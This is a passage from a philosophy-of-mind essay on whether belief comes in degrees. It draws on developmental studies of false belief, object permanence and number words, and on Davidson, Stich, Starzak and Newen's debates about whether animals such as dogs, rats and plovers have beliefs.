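If the spoken task is unfairly difficult, researchers should be able to find out why. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, suspected the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to be biased by one's own knowledge when thinking about someone who knows less. A child who has seen the marble go into the box must set that knowledge aside to answer for Sally. Ghrear and colleagues tested 230 children aged three to six and found that younger children were just as likely as older ones to pass a version in which their own knowledge didn't interfere.

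In one set of experiments, five-year-olds who had just finished a task requiring self-control became worse at predicting what a mistaken person would do. These children presumably still had the concept of belief. However, similar effects of mental tiredness in adults have often failed to replicate, so this finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, also thinks three-year-olds have the concept, but he denies that limited self-control can explain all their failures, because social and linguistic experience also affects when children pass. On his account, young children are still learning what people are doing when they talk about beliefs. If a stranger asks where Sally thinks the marble is, a child may suppose the stranger wants to know where the marble is, and helpfully tell him. Contextualists would accept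 the importance Westra gives to the conversation, though he still thinks there is a fact about what the child understands.

Making a task easier can also let children pass it for the wrong reason. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, argue that many children who pass are using a simpler rule that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know it and so will get it wrong. With only two hiding places, this rule gives the correct answer. The child says that Sally will go to the basket because it is the wrong place, and can do so without any idea of what Sally thinks. A high score on an easy version may therefore come from an understanding of belief that harder versions mask, or from this more limited rule. Adding a third, unused hiding place would help to separate the two, since a child following the rule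 has no reason to prefer the basket to another empty container.

#### Children close to understanding

Children also learn about different mental states in a fairly regular order. Wellman and David Liu built a scale from five tasks. Most children first learn that two people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can have a false belief, and finally that a person can feel one thing and show another. About 80% of more than 500 children in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany fitted this order. Children in China and Iran follow a slightly different order.

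A training study with 47 children, whose average age was 3.7 years, used this kind of scaling to find out who could benefit from evidence. The researchers gave some of the children repeated experience of people acting on false beliefs. Only children who had this experience and were already conceptually close to understanding false belief reliably learned to understand it. This is difficult to explain if all the children had the full concept from the start and merely needed practice with the questions. All the children had initially failed the false-belief task, but that result did not show how close each child was to understanding false belief, which was the most useful thing to know about them.

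Other training studies suggest that these abilities are connected. In *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief test spent two weeks learning either about belief or about desire and perception. Both groups improved compared with children who had learned about number. Deaf children of hearing parents often come to understand false belief late, and Wellman and Peterson taught some of them by drawing people's thoughts in bubbles. Their study had 43 children, including two comparison groups. The children who had the lessons improved on false belief and also moved along the broader scale.

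These abilities are connected, but they do not all develop at the same time. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational* reports a study of 316 preschoolers that used a chocolate box that turned out to contain crayons. The children were better at recognising that they had been wrong about the contents than at recognising that another child would be, although both questions concerned a false belief about the same box.

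#### The same children, month after month

A group of children can improve smoothly even if no child in it does. If 80% of five-year-olds pass a test, perhaps four in five always pass, or perhaps each child passes 80% of the time. In *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind*, Baker, Leslie and colleagues (2016) repeatedly tested 52 American and British children, aged 34 to 62 months at the start, to find out which. The children had a session about once a month and completed 21 trials on average, with new stories and objects each time and no feedback.

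For each child, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares the probability of her record if her chance of passing changed at some point with its probability if that chance stayed the same. They counted a factor of 3 in either direction as substantial evidence. Baker and colleagues set aside the nine children who passed their first three trials, because they had little room to improve. The other 43 divided as follows.

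| Evidence from the child's record | Children |
|---|---|
| Substantial evidence of a change | 9 |
| Weak evidence of a change | 9 |
| Substantial evidence of no change | 4 |
| Weak evidence of no change | 19 |
| No evidence either way | 2 |

Baker and colleagues saw a jump from nearly always failing to nearly always passing in only about 12% of the children. Others changed abruptly but less completely. One went from passing 12% of the time to 50%, and another from 40% to 100%. The four children with substantial evidence of no change failed almost everything throughout. Of the 19 with weak evidence of no change, Baker and colleagues call ten "stably unstable" because they passed between 10% and 90% of their trials over several months without settling. One of these ten had nearly the same overall score, about 50%, as a child who had jumped from failing to passing, so their averages would have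 looked the same.

Malinda Carpenter, a psychologist who did not take part in the study, said in Science News' *Learning curve not so smooth* that many researchers would be surprised by so little sudden insight if the results were replicated. The results are consistent with an earlier experiment. In *A microgenetic investigation of stability and continuity in theory of mind development*, Flynn studied 42 children, some of whom took eight tests every four weeks. Between sessions, 37% of the changes were improvements and 24% were regressions.

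The unsteady children are the best candidates for being in between, but there is little evidence about each of them. Twenty trials are too few to establish that a child's chance of passing stayed the same. The main analysis also compared only a sudden step with no change, so it would have classified a gradual improvement as one or the other. Science News reported that no child improved gradually and steadily, but this method cannot show that. The jumps also do not prove that any child came to understand in an instant, because the sessions were usually a month apart.

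Baker and colleagues favour a performance explanation. They think a child needs enough self-control and other mental resources to express what she understands, and that these resources increase over the years but fluctuate from day to day. They also suggest that a middling chance of passing may be a distinct state that deserves study, which is close to what Schwitzgebel wanted psychologists to say. Five of the children also did trials in which Sally saw the object move, and they consistently did well. That makes general inattention an unlikely explanation, although a child could pass those trials just by naming the object's real location.

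The rule that Fabricius and colleagues describe offers another explanation. Baker and colleagues always used three hiding places, so a child who thought only that Sally would get it wrong would have had two empty places to choose from, and would have passed about half of these trials for as long as she kept using the rule. Her scores would suggest a partial understanding of belief even though she fully understood a simpler rule. Counting how often the unsteady children chose the place that nobody had used would show how many of them were doing this.

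The false-belief studies seem to me to fit the view that children acquire several connected abilities in a rough order, and that at least some of these abilities are unreliable for a long time. Masking explains some of the failures, since children do better on easier tasks, but it doesn't explain why only some of the children who failed could learn from evidence. The most useful experiment would test the same children every few days on easy and difficult versions of one task. Children who were unsteady only on the difficult version would have had the ability all along, but if they were unsteady on both, it would be hard to deny that their understanding was incomplete.

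### Hidden toys

Psychologists have had a similar argument about much younger children. Jean Piaget noticed that infants of about seven months will grab a toy they can see but do not try to get it once a cloth covers it. He concluded that they do not yet understand that objects continue to exist out of sight, an understanding he called object permanence. A few months later they search under the cloth, but if they have found the toy several times in one place and then watch someone hide it in a second, they still search in the first.

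Looking times again suggest an earlier ability. In 1985 Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung all the way through the space where the hidden box should have been than when it stopped against the box. Critics replied that infants might prefer the fuller movement because they had already watched it many times.

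If infants do remember the box, it is puzzling that they don't reach for hidden toys for several more months. One explanation is that they know the toy is there but can't yet plan to remove a cover and then take what is under it. Yuko Munakata, James McClelland, Mark Johnson and Robert Siegler tested this in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997). They taught seven-month-olds simple actions for retrieving a toy from behind a screen. The infants retrieved it more often when the screen was transparent than when it was opaque, although the actions were the same. So difficulty with planning could not be the whole explanation.

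Munakata and her colleagues proposed that an infant's representation of a hidden object can be stronger or weaker. They built a small neural network that learned to predict its next visual input as a screen passed in front of a ball. With experience, the network became better at maintaining its internal activity for the ball while it was hidden. A weak signal was enough to produce the network's equivalent of longer looking, but reaching needed a stronger one. The researchers had made the reaching part of the network learn more slowly, so the simulation shows only that one strengthening representation could produce the delay in reaching seen in infants.

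Adele Diamond's work on the search error fits this proposal well. In a 1985 study, she followed 25 infants and varied how long they had to wait before searching. At seven and a half months, a delay of under two seconds was enough to produce the error. The delay they could tolerate then grew by about two seconds a month, exceeding ten seconds at twelve months. A nine-month-old can thus search correctly after a short wait and incorrectly after a longer one, so the question of whether she has object permanence has no good answer unless it specifies the wait. Diamond attributed the error partly to infants' difficulty in stopping a reach that had worked before, so these results do not rule out a performance explanation.

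If an infant's knowledge of hidden objects is a graded representation, an infant who reliably reaches for a hidden toy should also show by her looking that she expects it to be there, given the same toy and the same delay, because a representation strong enough for the harder response is strong enough for the easier one. This would not follow if reaching and looking depended on separate abilities. Infants who reached correctly but showed no such expectation would count against Munakata's view. On present evidence, object permanence is the most convincing example of a graded state among these cases. A weak representation here is one that fades quickly or is overridden by what the infant can see, rather than one held with little confidence.

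### Learning what "three" means

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" while pointing to objects. In the early 1990s Karen Wynn showed that children who do this may understand little about numbers. In her "give me N" task, the experimenter asks the child for N toys from a pile. Some children hand over one toy when asked for one and a handful when asked for any other number. Psychologists call them one-knowers. Several months later the same children can also give two, then three, and sometimes four. After that they seem to figure out how counting works, and can use it to give any number they can count to. The sequence commonly takes more than a year.

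Researchers usually count children as two-knowers if they give two toys at least two-thirds of the times they are asked for two, and don't often give two when asked for another number. This rule assigns a definite level to children whose answers are inconsistent, so it can make the stages look sharper than they are.

Children know something about a number word before they meet this standard. Wynn showed one-knowers a picture of a single object and a picture of several, and found that they chose the several when asked for a larger number. A one-knower knows that "three" does not mean one, but she can't tell three from four, much like Stalnaker's girl who is still learning what a doctor is. Katie Wagner, Junyi Chu and David Barner reanalysed earlier results from Wynn's task in *Do Children's Number Words Begin Noisy?* (2019) and concluded that children first give the small number words approximate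 meanings and make them exact later. They found no reliable evidence that this happens with larger numbers.

The stages are also less stable near their boundaries. In *Assessing the Knower-Level Framework* (2022), Elisabeth Marchand and colleagues gave 81 children the task twice in a single session. The two results agreed well overall but very poorly for some levels. A child classified as a three-knower might be classified as a two-knower or a four-knower twenty minutes later, without having learned or forgotten anything.

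Some psychologists once argued that children understand counting from the beginning but fail Wynn's task because it is too demanding. Mathieu Le Corre and colleagues tested this in 2006 by giving two-, three- and four-year-olds both easy and difficult counting tasks. With a few exceptions, children who did not show that they understood counting on the difficult tasks did not show it on the easy ones either. This is strong evidence that the difficulty of the tasks was not hiding what the children understood, and research on false belief most needs the same kind of comparison. Tests that rely on speech may still miss a little of what children know, since Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues found in 2015 that children were better at labelling small sets with their fingers than with number words they had not yet learned.

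Children therefore learn number words in a series of small steps, with a period of partial understanding before each one. A child can use "two" reliably while she has only a rough idea of "three", so her understanding of number is partial even though she fully understands some words. The last step is also less decisive than it seems. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and Barner reported in 2012 that many children who could count out any number of toys did not know that adding one toy to a box of five makes six. To say when such a child came to understand counting, a psychologist would first have to decide whether understanding it requires knowing this.

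## Whether having beliefs at all is a matter of degree

A two-year-old who does not yet know what "three" means already has many beliefs about her cup and her brother. A creature that is only beginning to have beliefs, or that never has more than a few, is harder to describe. Davidson thought no creature could have just one or two beliefs, because beliefs get their content from each other. If he was right, a child cannot acquire her first beliefs one at a time, the way she later learns number words.

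### The dog and the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, paws at the trunk of the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

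In *Rational Animals*, Davidson pointed out that this oak was also the oldest tree nearby. He asked whether the dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree, or that it has chosen the same tree as last time. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others, since she may not know how old the oak is. Davidson could hardly make sense of the questions when they were about a dog.

One could say that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat is up it, without saying how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answered that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

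His reasoning can be set out in steps.

1. A belief has a definite content, so believing that the cat is in the oak is different from believing that it is in the oldest tree.
2. A belief has its content because of how it connects with the believer's other beliefs.
3. There must be many of these other beliefs, since each of them also depends on others.
4. Most of them must be true, and they must be roughly consistent.
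5. A creature without language does not have such a network.
6. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Steps 2 to 4 make up holism about belief. Davidson supported step 2 by distinguishing concepts from the ability to tell things apart. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but he denied that this gives them the concept of a cat. He thought that to have the concept, a creature must understand that it could mistake something else for a cat. On step 3, he never said how many beliefs are enough, and he thought there was no fixed list of things that someone must believe about cats or trees.

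Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, quotes Davidson's example for step 4. Some ancient people supposedly believed that the Earth was flat. But if they had no idea that it was one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, were they thinking about the Earth at all? Davidson didn't answer, and wanted only to shake our confidence that they were. The same doubt would apply to the child with the hollow Earth, but it seems exaggerated in her case because she has many true beliefs about the ground she stands on and learned the word "Earth" from adults who use it correctly.

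Step 5 is the weakest. Davidson argued that, wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs that the dog would need and that we have no idea how to test for. This shows only that we can't tell whether the dog has the network. His assumption that an observer can, in favourable circumstances, tell what a creature believes gives some support to the conclusion that the dog lacks it. But he conceded that holism suggests only that there probably can't be much thought without language. To rule out any thought without language, he relied on a separate argument about surprise, which is meant to show that a believer needs the concept of belief.

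Davidson accepted that we have no better way to explain what dogs do than by attributing beliefs and desires to them, but he denied that this proves they have any. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might best explain one's behaviour by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, which would be reasonable but false. The comparison shows that a useful explanation can be false. It gives no reason to think that the explanation of dogs' behaviour is false, since, as Davidson admitted, animals resemble us far more than missiles do.

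### The missing vocabulary

If beliefs depend on one another, and on desires and intentions too, it is hard to see how anyone acquires them. Davidson took this up in a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*. He accepted that every child goes from having no thoughts to having them, with steps in between. We can describe a baby's brain and movements in the language of neurology, and an adult's actions in the language of reasons, but for a child just starting to use a few words, "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

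It is too generous to say that a child learning to talk means what an adult would mean by the same words. Davidson thought a mouse with the right vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without understanding anything by it. But the child, unlike the mouse, is on the way to understanding, and Davidson suspected that it might be impossible to describe this in-between stage adequately.

In *Davidson's Challenge*, his lecture slides on the origins of mind, Stephen Butterfill argues that studying how knowledge begins will require new concepts, not just new words, because common sense and psychological theory both developed their tools for describing adults. Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, traces the difficulty to Davidson's own idea of thought, which she thinks suits questions about knowledge but cannot explain how thought emerges. She looks instead for continuities between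 creatures that think and creatures that do not.

Davidson argued that triangulation comes before thought and makes it possible. Two creatures triangulate when they react to the same thing in the world and also to each other's reactions, as monkeys do when one gives an alarm call and the rest take cover. But Davidson did not regard this as a small amount of thought. He held that these monkeys have no beliefs, however complex their behaviour is.

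### Fido's bone

Stich agreed with much of Davidson's holism but drew a different conclusion from it. His example is a dog called Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then digs in the right place.

There is a good case that Fido, a dog, has beliefs. When a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and fetches one hours later while eating salty crisps, we explain his action by his beliefs and desires. The same kind of explanation fits Fido's behavior, and nobody has a better one. Humans and other mammals are so closely related that it would be strange if such explanations worked only for humans.

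Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soya. We would not say that a person this ignorant, with no hope of learning better, had beliefs about bones, and the same goes for meat, yards and burying.

The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that animal psychologists might eventually find out exactly what dogs believe. Stich imagined that they succeed and produce a long list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that make a dog, Fido, treat something as a bone. Stich argued that it still wouldn't be right to say Fido believes that an object with those properties is in front of him, since only someone who knew geometry and chemistry could believe that. More research on Fido wouldn't help, because the problem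 comes from how we describe beliefs. We can say what someone believes only if their other beliefs on the subject are largely like ours.

Stich thought that a creature's other beliefs must be shared with us, whereas Davidson thought they must be true. A creature with no false beliefs could still share too few of ours for us to describe what it thinks, but that wouldn't prevent it from having beliefs. A scientist in the distant future might teach a theory unlike anything known today. We couldn't state her beliefs, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had none.

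A dog may have states that interact with its desires and perceptions as beliefs do, although nobody can put their content into words. Stich saw problems both with calling these states beliefs and with refusing to. If we can't say what a state is about, we can't say whether it is true or false, or whether an inference from it is good. But if we require beliefs to have content we can state, the boundary of belief will depend on how much a creature's opinions resemble ours, which is no use to a science of behaviour. Stich paraphrased his young son's view of whether animals have beliefs, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," and concluded that the ordinary concept of belief does not settle the matter.

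Stich's argument does not establish that belief comes in degrees, though his son's answer sounds like that claim. The argument leaves open the possibility that Fido's states are not partial at all, and that the meaning of our word "belief" simply doesn't settle whether they count as beliefs.

### What Mrs T still believed

Stich tested holism on someone who had lost the network of beliefs she once had. In a 1983 chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he described Mrs T, a real woman who had worked for his family, though he simplified her history. She was a young woman with a keen interest in politics when President McKinley was assassinated in 1901, and in her sixties she still liked to explain the consequences. In her seventies her memory began to fail. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting. Later she couldn't say how the Senate differed from the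 House, then what a president did, or who George Washington was.

Some weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was, and she couldn't remember whether she had died. When asked again what had happened to McKinley, she gave the same answer.

Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed it. He used this against theories on which a stored sentence counts as a particular belief because of how it would interact with other beliefs if the person had them. Mrs T's sentence would pass that test, because if she regained her other memories, she would draw the same conclusions from it as before. People's judgment about her seems to depend on what else she actually believes, as holism implies.

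The example assumes that the disease erased her memories. In a real patient, the memories might still be stored but inaccessible, and a representationalist could then say that she has the belief but can't use it. Stich also warned that intuitions about such cases shift depending on how the question is asked.

Even if we accept the common verdict, Mrs T's case supports only part of Davidson's argument. She surely didn't stop believing that McKinley had been assassinated when she forgot how long a president serves, so a belief can survive the loss of much of its network. She lost the surrounding beliefs a few at a time, so there was probably no particular day on which she stopped believing it. Holism explains why the loss mattered, but it doesn't determine how much she had to lose before she no longer held the belief.

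She had lost nearly everything she knew about politics and death, but she could still hold other beliefs. She told Stich, correctly, that she used to know these things, which showed some understanding of her own condition.

Her case is a poor guide to dogs. She can still produce the sentence but can do almost nothing else with it, whereas Fido has no sentence, but something he has stored sends him to the right part of the yard. If her words don't express a belief because nothing connects them to the rest of her thinking, then a state that connects with many other things may be a belief even without words.

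Stich found that when two people share more of the network, judgments about whether they believe the same thing become less definite. Suppose future scientists say that the Hindenburg airship exploded because it was full of hydrogen, but have a radically different theory of hydrogen. When Stich asked whether they believe the same thing as someone who says this today, most people felt that the answer was yes and no. This shows that two people's beliefs can be more or less alike, but not that either person only partly has a belief, since the scientists and the person today are all ordinary believers.

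### Belief as information with many uses

The most developed case for degrees is in Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. They begin with an argument that covers both Davidson and Stich, and they reject both its premises. According to this argument, we may say that animals have beliefs only if we can say which beliefs they have, and we can't, so we may not say that they have beliefs.

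Starzak and Newen reply to the first that we can discover that an animal has beliefs before we know what any of them are. Suppose Harry believes that the sun is shining. He may go to the beach because he wants a tan, or stay at home because he is afraid of skin cancer. We can't tell what he will do from this belief alone, because his actions also depend on his other beliefs and on what he wants. Starzak and Newen therefore look for information that can lead to many different actions depending on what it combines with.

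They call such information decoupled, a term from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Information is decoupled from any particular response if having it does not by itself determine what the animal will do. It is combinable if the animal can put it together with other information and with a variety of desires. Researchers cannot identify either feature from a single action, however clever it looks, so they have to study what an animal does in many situations and how its behaviour changes.

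Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid from the body triggers the removal, so the ants do not need to believe that the nestmate is dead. Anyone who knows that an ant has registered the smell can predict fairly precisely what it will do. Its route will vary with the obstacles it meets, but Starzak and Newen regard these adjustments as further triggered responses. Ruth Millikan calls the ant's inner state a "pushmi-pullyu representation", which registers how things are and directs what to do about it at the same time.

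A piping plover is harder to classify. When a predator on foot approaches the nest, the bird drags a wing as if it were broken, draws the predator away and then flies off. Plovers also learn to treat particular people as harmless if those people have come near the nest before without attacking it. Starzak and Newen still think that the plover's representation of a predator is tied to the display. Learning changes when the bird performs the display but does not give it anything new to do with the information, so learning alone is not enough for belief.

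Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, describes the plover as even less flexible, performing the display whenever a predator comes close to the nest, even if there are no eggs or young to protect. Both descriptions draw on Carolyn Ristau's field studies, and on either one the display gives little reason to think the bird plans to deceive anybody.

Vervet monkeys use some of their knowledge flexibly and some rigidly. A vervet that notices an eagle, a snake or a leopard escapes in the way that suits that predator, and it seems to use its information about predators for little else. But vervets use their knowledge of kinship and rank in many different dealings with each other. Davidson chose alarm calls as his example of behaviour that looks thoughtful without involving any thought. If more flexible use makes knowledge more belief-like, he picked the monkeys' least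 belief-like knowledge, and their social knowledge would have been a harder case for him.

Starzak and Newen consider whether an animal's information is decoupled from immediate responses and how flexibly it combines with other information. Birds that store food and return for it later, such as scrub-jays, may have the first feature without much of the second. The bird keeps the information until something else, such as hunger, leads it to search, so the information is decoupled from any immediate response. But the bird might be able to use the memory only for finding food again, in which case the information would combine with very little. Starzak and Newen answer that these birds do have some flexibility, and that such limited flexibility is common among animals. They call states with this limited flexibility "belief-like".

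Their main claim is that decoupling and combinability both come in degrees, so a state can be more or less belief-like. An animal might be able to use a piece of information for only one action, for three or four, or for almost anything it can do. They think complete decoupling is a misleading standard because even human beliefs don't meet it, since each comes with typical tendencies to act.

#### Taking in new evidence

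Besides flexible use, Starzak and Newen require a believer to have what they call epistemic dispositions, which are tendencies in how it handles information. It must be sensitive to new information, group this with what it already has about the same object or kind of situation, and adjust its existing information when the evidence changes. This requires the information to have some internal structure, so that the animal can represent one object as having several properties and the same property as belonging to several objects. Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex could do this, as he could classify an object separately by its colour, shape and material.

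Rats in a maze with eight arms illustrate all these requirements. They can learn that ordinary food in the second arm in the morning means chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. This might be just a habit, but Starzak and Newen think the rat combines separate pieces of information about the kind of food, the place and the time of day. It changes its expectation according to what it finds in the morning. Rats can also learn to treat the same maze as two independent sets of three arms and ignore the other two arms. Starzak and Newen conclude that the rat believes there will be chocolate in the seventh arm at midday.

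They guess that one-year-old children would handle the maze much as the rats do, and that five-year-olds would understand the rule far better because they could connect it with much more. Nobody has compared rats and children in this way, so the guess is not evidence for their view, but it does show how they would describe development. On their account, the child acquires richer connections and better ways of revising what she thinks, without ever switching from having no beliefs to having them.

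The terms "decoupled" and "combinable" are a partial answer to Davidson's complaint about vocabulary. They describe some of what lies between neurons and an adult's reasons, and researchers can test whether they apply. A psychologist can use them to say what has changed in a child from one month to the next.

#### Saying what the animal believes

Starzak and Newen answer the second premise by arguing that we rarely state anyone's beliefs exactly. A boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks that Ms Sanchez is too strict. Davy does not know his teacher's name, but the report still explains why he is crying. No two people have identical networks of beliefs, so if holism made approximate descriptions worthless, nobody could say what anybody else believed.

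Starzak and Newen say that we adjust descriptions of beliefs to the kind of believer we have in mind. When we say a three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't assume she could define "uncle". The description is useful because it explains why she starts painting a picture for him. A description of a rat's belief needs a much larger adjustment, but they think people and many animals represent objects, space and number similarly enough for the description to be informative.

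Hans-Johann Glock also thinks that animals can have simple thoughts, but he is less comfortable with how we describe them, because our language for reporting thoughts has connections that go well beyond anything animals do. This seems a fair criticism of the rat example. "There will be chocolate in the seventh arm at midday" uses a number and a time of day, while the rat may represent something closer to a particular place under a particular light.

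### How much flexibility is enough

Starzak and Newen hold that flexibility measures how belief-like an animal's states are, but that a little of it doesn't make an animal a believer. Almost every animal shows some flexibility, and if a frog had beliefs just because it snaps at flies in slightly different ways, the word "belief" would apply too widely to explain anything. Starzak and Newen agree that discovering beliefs in frogs should be big news and not the result of changing a definition.

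The reply is reasonable, but the measure is not yet precise. Researchers would have to decide what counts as a different use of information. For example, a plover that stays on its nest when a harmless person walks past could be using what it knows in a second way, or just not responding in the usual way. There are also at least three quantities to measure: how loosely the information is tied to a response, how much it can combine with, and how well the animal revises it. One species may do better on the first and another on the third, and the theory has no rule for combining them. Researchers can still rank some cases confidently, since a rat's information about the maze is more belief-like than an ant's response to oleic acid in every respect.

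Behaviour can also mislead, because a creature may be physically unable to act on what it believes. An animal without hands may have fewer ways than an ape to show what it knows. Starzak and Newen allow for this in principle, since they treat flexible behaviour as evidence of how an animal's inner states are organised, rather than as belief itself. In practice, researchers would have to compare what each animal does with what its body allows it to do.

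Peter Carruthers has proposed a different explanation for these differences between species. He thinks that a representation is either tied to a response or fully decoupled, and that some animals are less flexible because they have less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. On his view, belief is all or nothing, but the capacity to use beliefs varies. Starzak and Newen call the idea about memory interesting but think it unlikely that evolution went from complete coupling to complete decoupling without intermediate stages. Their objection is a plausible guess about evolutionary history.

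The vervet evidence alone can't settle this disagreement, because Carruthers could say that vervets' information about predators is fully coupled and their social information fully decoupled. The best evidence that belief comes in degrees would be an animal that uses a piece of information for several purposes but never for another that would benefit it, even when the task requires no unfamiliar movement and hardly any memory. Food-storing birds may be an example, but only if their limits persist when researchers make the tasks easier.

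### Whether "belief-like" avoids the question

Someone who asks whether rats have beliefs may feel that "their states are fairly belief-like" is not an answer. Starzak and Newen answer both yes and no, depending on what "belief" means. If we reserve the word for the kind of belief people express in language, rats do not have beliefs, but neither do people much of the time, since much of what guides human action never takes the form of a sentence. Some animals do have beliefs in the ordinary sense we apply to people. Their answer goes further than Stich's because it identifies which features the animal has and which it lacks.

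Showing that animal states are belief-like to varying degrees is not enough to show that animals believe to varying degrees, because a thing can resemble an X to some degree without being an X to any degree. A wooden duck may be very duck-like, and a better carving would be more so, but neither is partly a duck. Starzak and Newen's own definition requires information that is "sufficiently decoupled" from motivation, which sounds like a threshold, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies.

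They could answer that a wooden duck lacks the insides of a duck, whereas the rat's states share the features that make something a belief. This is a good answer if those features are all there is to belief. Davidson would say they are not, because the rat doesn't understand that it could be mistaken.

Curry gives another reason why the answer might be both yes and no. He thinks people use the word "belief" for two things. In everyday life we attribute attitudes, which are patterns of acting, reacting and feeling as if the world were a certain way. Some cognitive scientists use the same word for inner states that cause behaviour. One evening at 7.28, Curry's cats were meowing and pacing because they believed it was dinner time, although he does not feed them until nine. He has no doubt that they had the attitude. Research would have to establish whether they also had an inner state of the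 kind these scientists call a belief.

If Curry is right, some apparent cases of partial belief come from confusing whether a creature has the attitude with whether it has the inner state. A cat could fully have the attitude while fully lacking the inner state. But even with this distinction, some cases still call for degrees because, as Schwitzgebel has argued, a pattern of dispositions can fit a description more or less well.

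### A fuzzy boundary or a matter of degree

A concept can have borderline cases without coming in degrees. Viruses are a borderline case of life, but an oak isn't more alive than a patch of moss. Similarly, there might be no definite answer to whether some simple animals have beliefs, while every more complex animal has them in the same sense that people do.

*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, defends this kind of view. It treats belief as a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it, and proposes two tests for whether a species has it. Some of the animal's representations should have a language-like structure, and the animal should form, store and update them much as people do. The abstract cites evidence of logical inference in several species and tentative evidence of abstract representation in honeybees and bumblebees. It also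 mentions that some animals seem to reduce conflict among their attitudes as people do, for instance by valuing a reward more after working hard for it.

These features can occur separately, so a species may have only some of them. According to the abstract, it follows that the lower boundary of belief is fuzzy, and this fuzziness results from belief being a natural kind. The abstract also expresses confidence that a vast number of species are above the boundary. This doesn't imply that a chimpanzee's beliefs are any less beliefs than a person's, so it would be a mistake to infer from borderline species that belief comes in degrees.

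A category is a good candidate for a natural kind if its features usually occur together for some underlying reason. The more easily the features of belief can occur separately, the weaker the case that belief is a natural kind. If most species had nearly all of these features or nearly none, and only a few fell in between, that would support a natural kind with a fuzzy boundary. If species had them in every combination, Starzak and Newen's description would fit better. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* raises a related doubt about whether similar behaviour in people and animals is a good enough reason to think the same psychological kind is behind it.

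Both views can account for bees, so the example does little to decide between them. A bee has to learn how the sun moves across the sky where it lives, and it stores the direction of a food source and updates it before dancing to show other bees the way. But it cannot use this information as flexibly as a rat or a scrub-jay can. Starzak and Newen would call the bee's information belief-like to a modest degree, and someone who thinks belief has a fuzzy lower boundary could call the bee a borderline case.

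The two views differ more clearly over animals well above the boundary. Suppose a chimpanzee forms, stores and revises information about where food is just as a person does, but can combine it with less other information. On the natural-kind view, both believe the food is there, and the chimpanzee has fewer beliefs to combine with that one. Starzak and Newen would say the chimpanzee's state is somewhat less belief-like than the person's. Their measure is useful for comparing the two, but it gives no reason to deny that the chimpanzee believes the food is there.

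## Whether believing requires the ability to deliberate

A chimpanzee may believe that there is food behind a rock without ever having asked itself whether there is. People ask themselves such questions, weigh the evidence, and make up their minds, and they can usually say afterwards what they think and why. Philosophers disagree about whether a creature that can't do these things has beliefs.

### The steps of forming a belief

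Suppose a librarian tells Amina, a student, that the library closes at five on Fridays. Forming and keeping a belief about this can involve seven steps.

1. Taking in information: she hears and understands the librarian.
2. Storing it: on Thursday she still remembers.
3. Revising it: a notice by the door gives six o'clock, and she starts to expect six.
4. Noticing conflict: she realises that the notice and the librarian can't both be right.
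5. Weighing reasons: the notice is two years old, and the librarian works there every Friday.
6. Settling the question: she concludes that the library closes at five and stops looking into it.
7. Knowing what she believes: when a friend asks, she can say that she thinks it closes at five.

A person or animal can manage some of these steps without the others. A man with severe amnesia may weigh the evidence in front of him sensibly and forget his conclusion minutes later. The rats in the eight-armed maze adjust what they expect at midday to what they find in the morning, though nobody has shown that they compare reasons for and against. Revising a belief doesn't require noticing a conflict, because new information can replace the old.

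How much a creature needs the fourth step depends on how it stores information. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a map with a set of sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, but changing one sentence leaves the others unchanged until someone works out the consequences. A creature that kept all its information on one map would rarely contradict itself, so it would have little need to be able to notice contradictions.

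*Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman 2005) shows that the later steps can also occur separately. People can idly wonder whether it will rain without trying to reach a conclusion. A nervous passenger can work out that her plane won't crash and still believe that it will. A man may say he believes his cough is harmless and go out in the cold in light clothes, but if he keeps taking his temperature and reading about lung cancer, he is probably only assuming so. Finding out what one already believes also requires a different method from making up one's mind. One has to ask oneself the question and notice the first answer that comes, because reasoning about it might change the belief.

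Hardly anyone doubts that a believer must take in information and keep it. The philosopher Grace Helton notes that many people also require something like the third step. They hold that a state that doesn't respond to evidence in the right way isn't a belief, though it may be a pretence or a passing thought. The arguments about deliberation concern the other four steps.

### Davidson's argument from surprise

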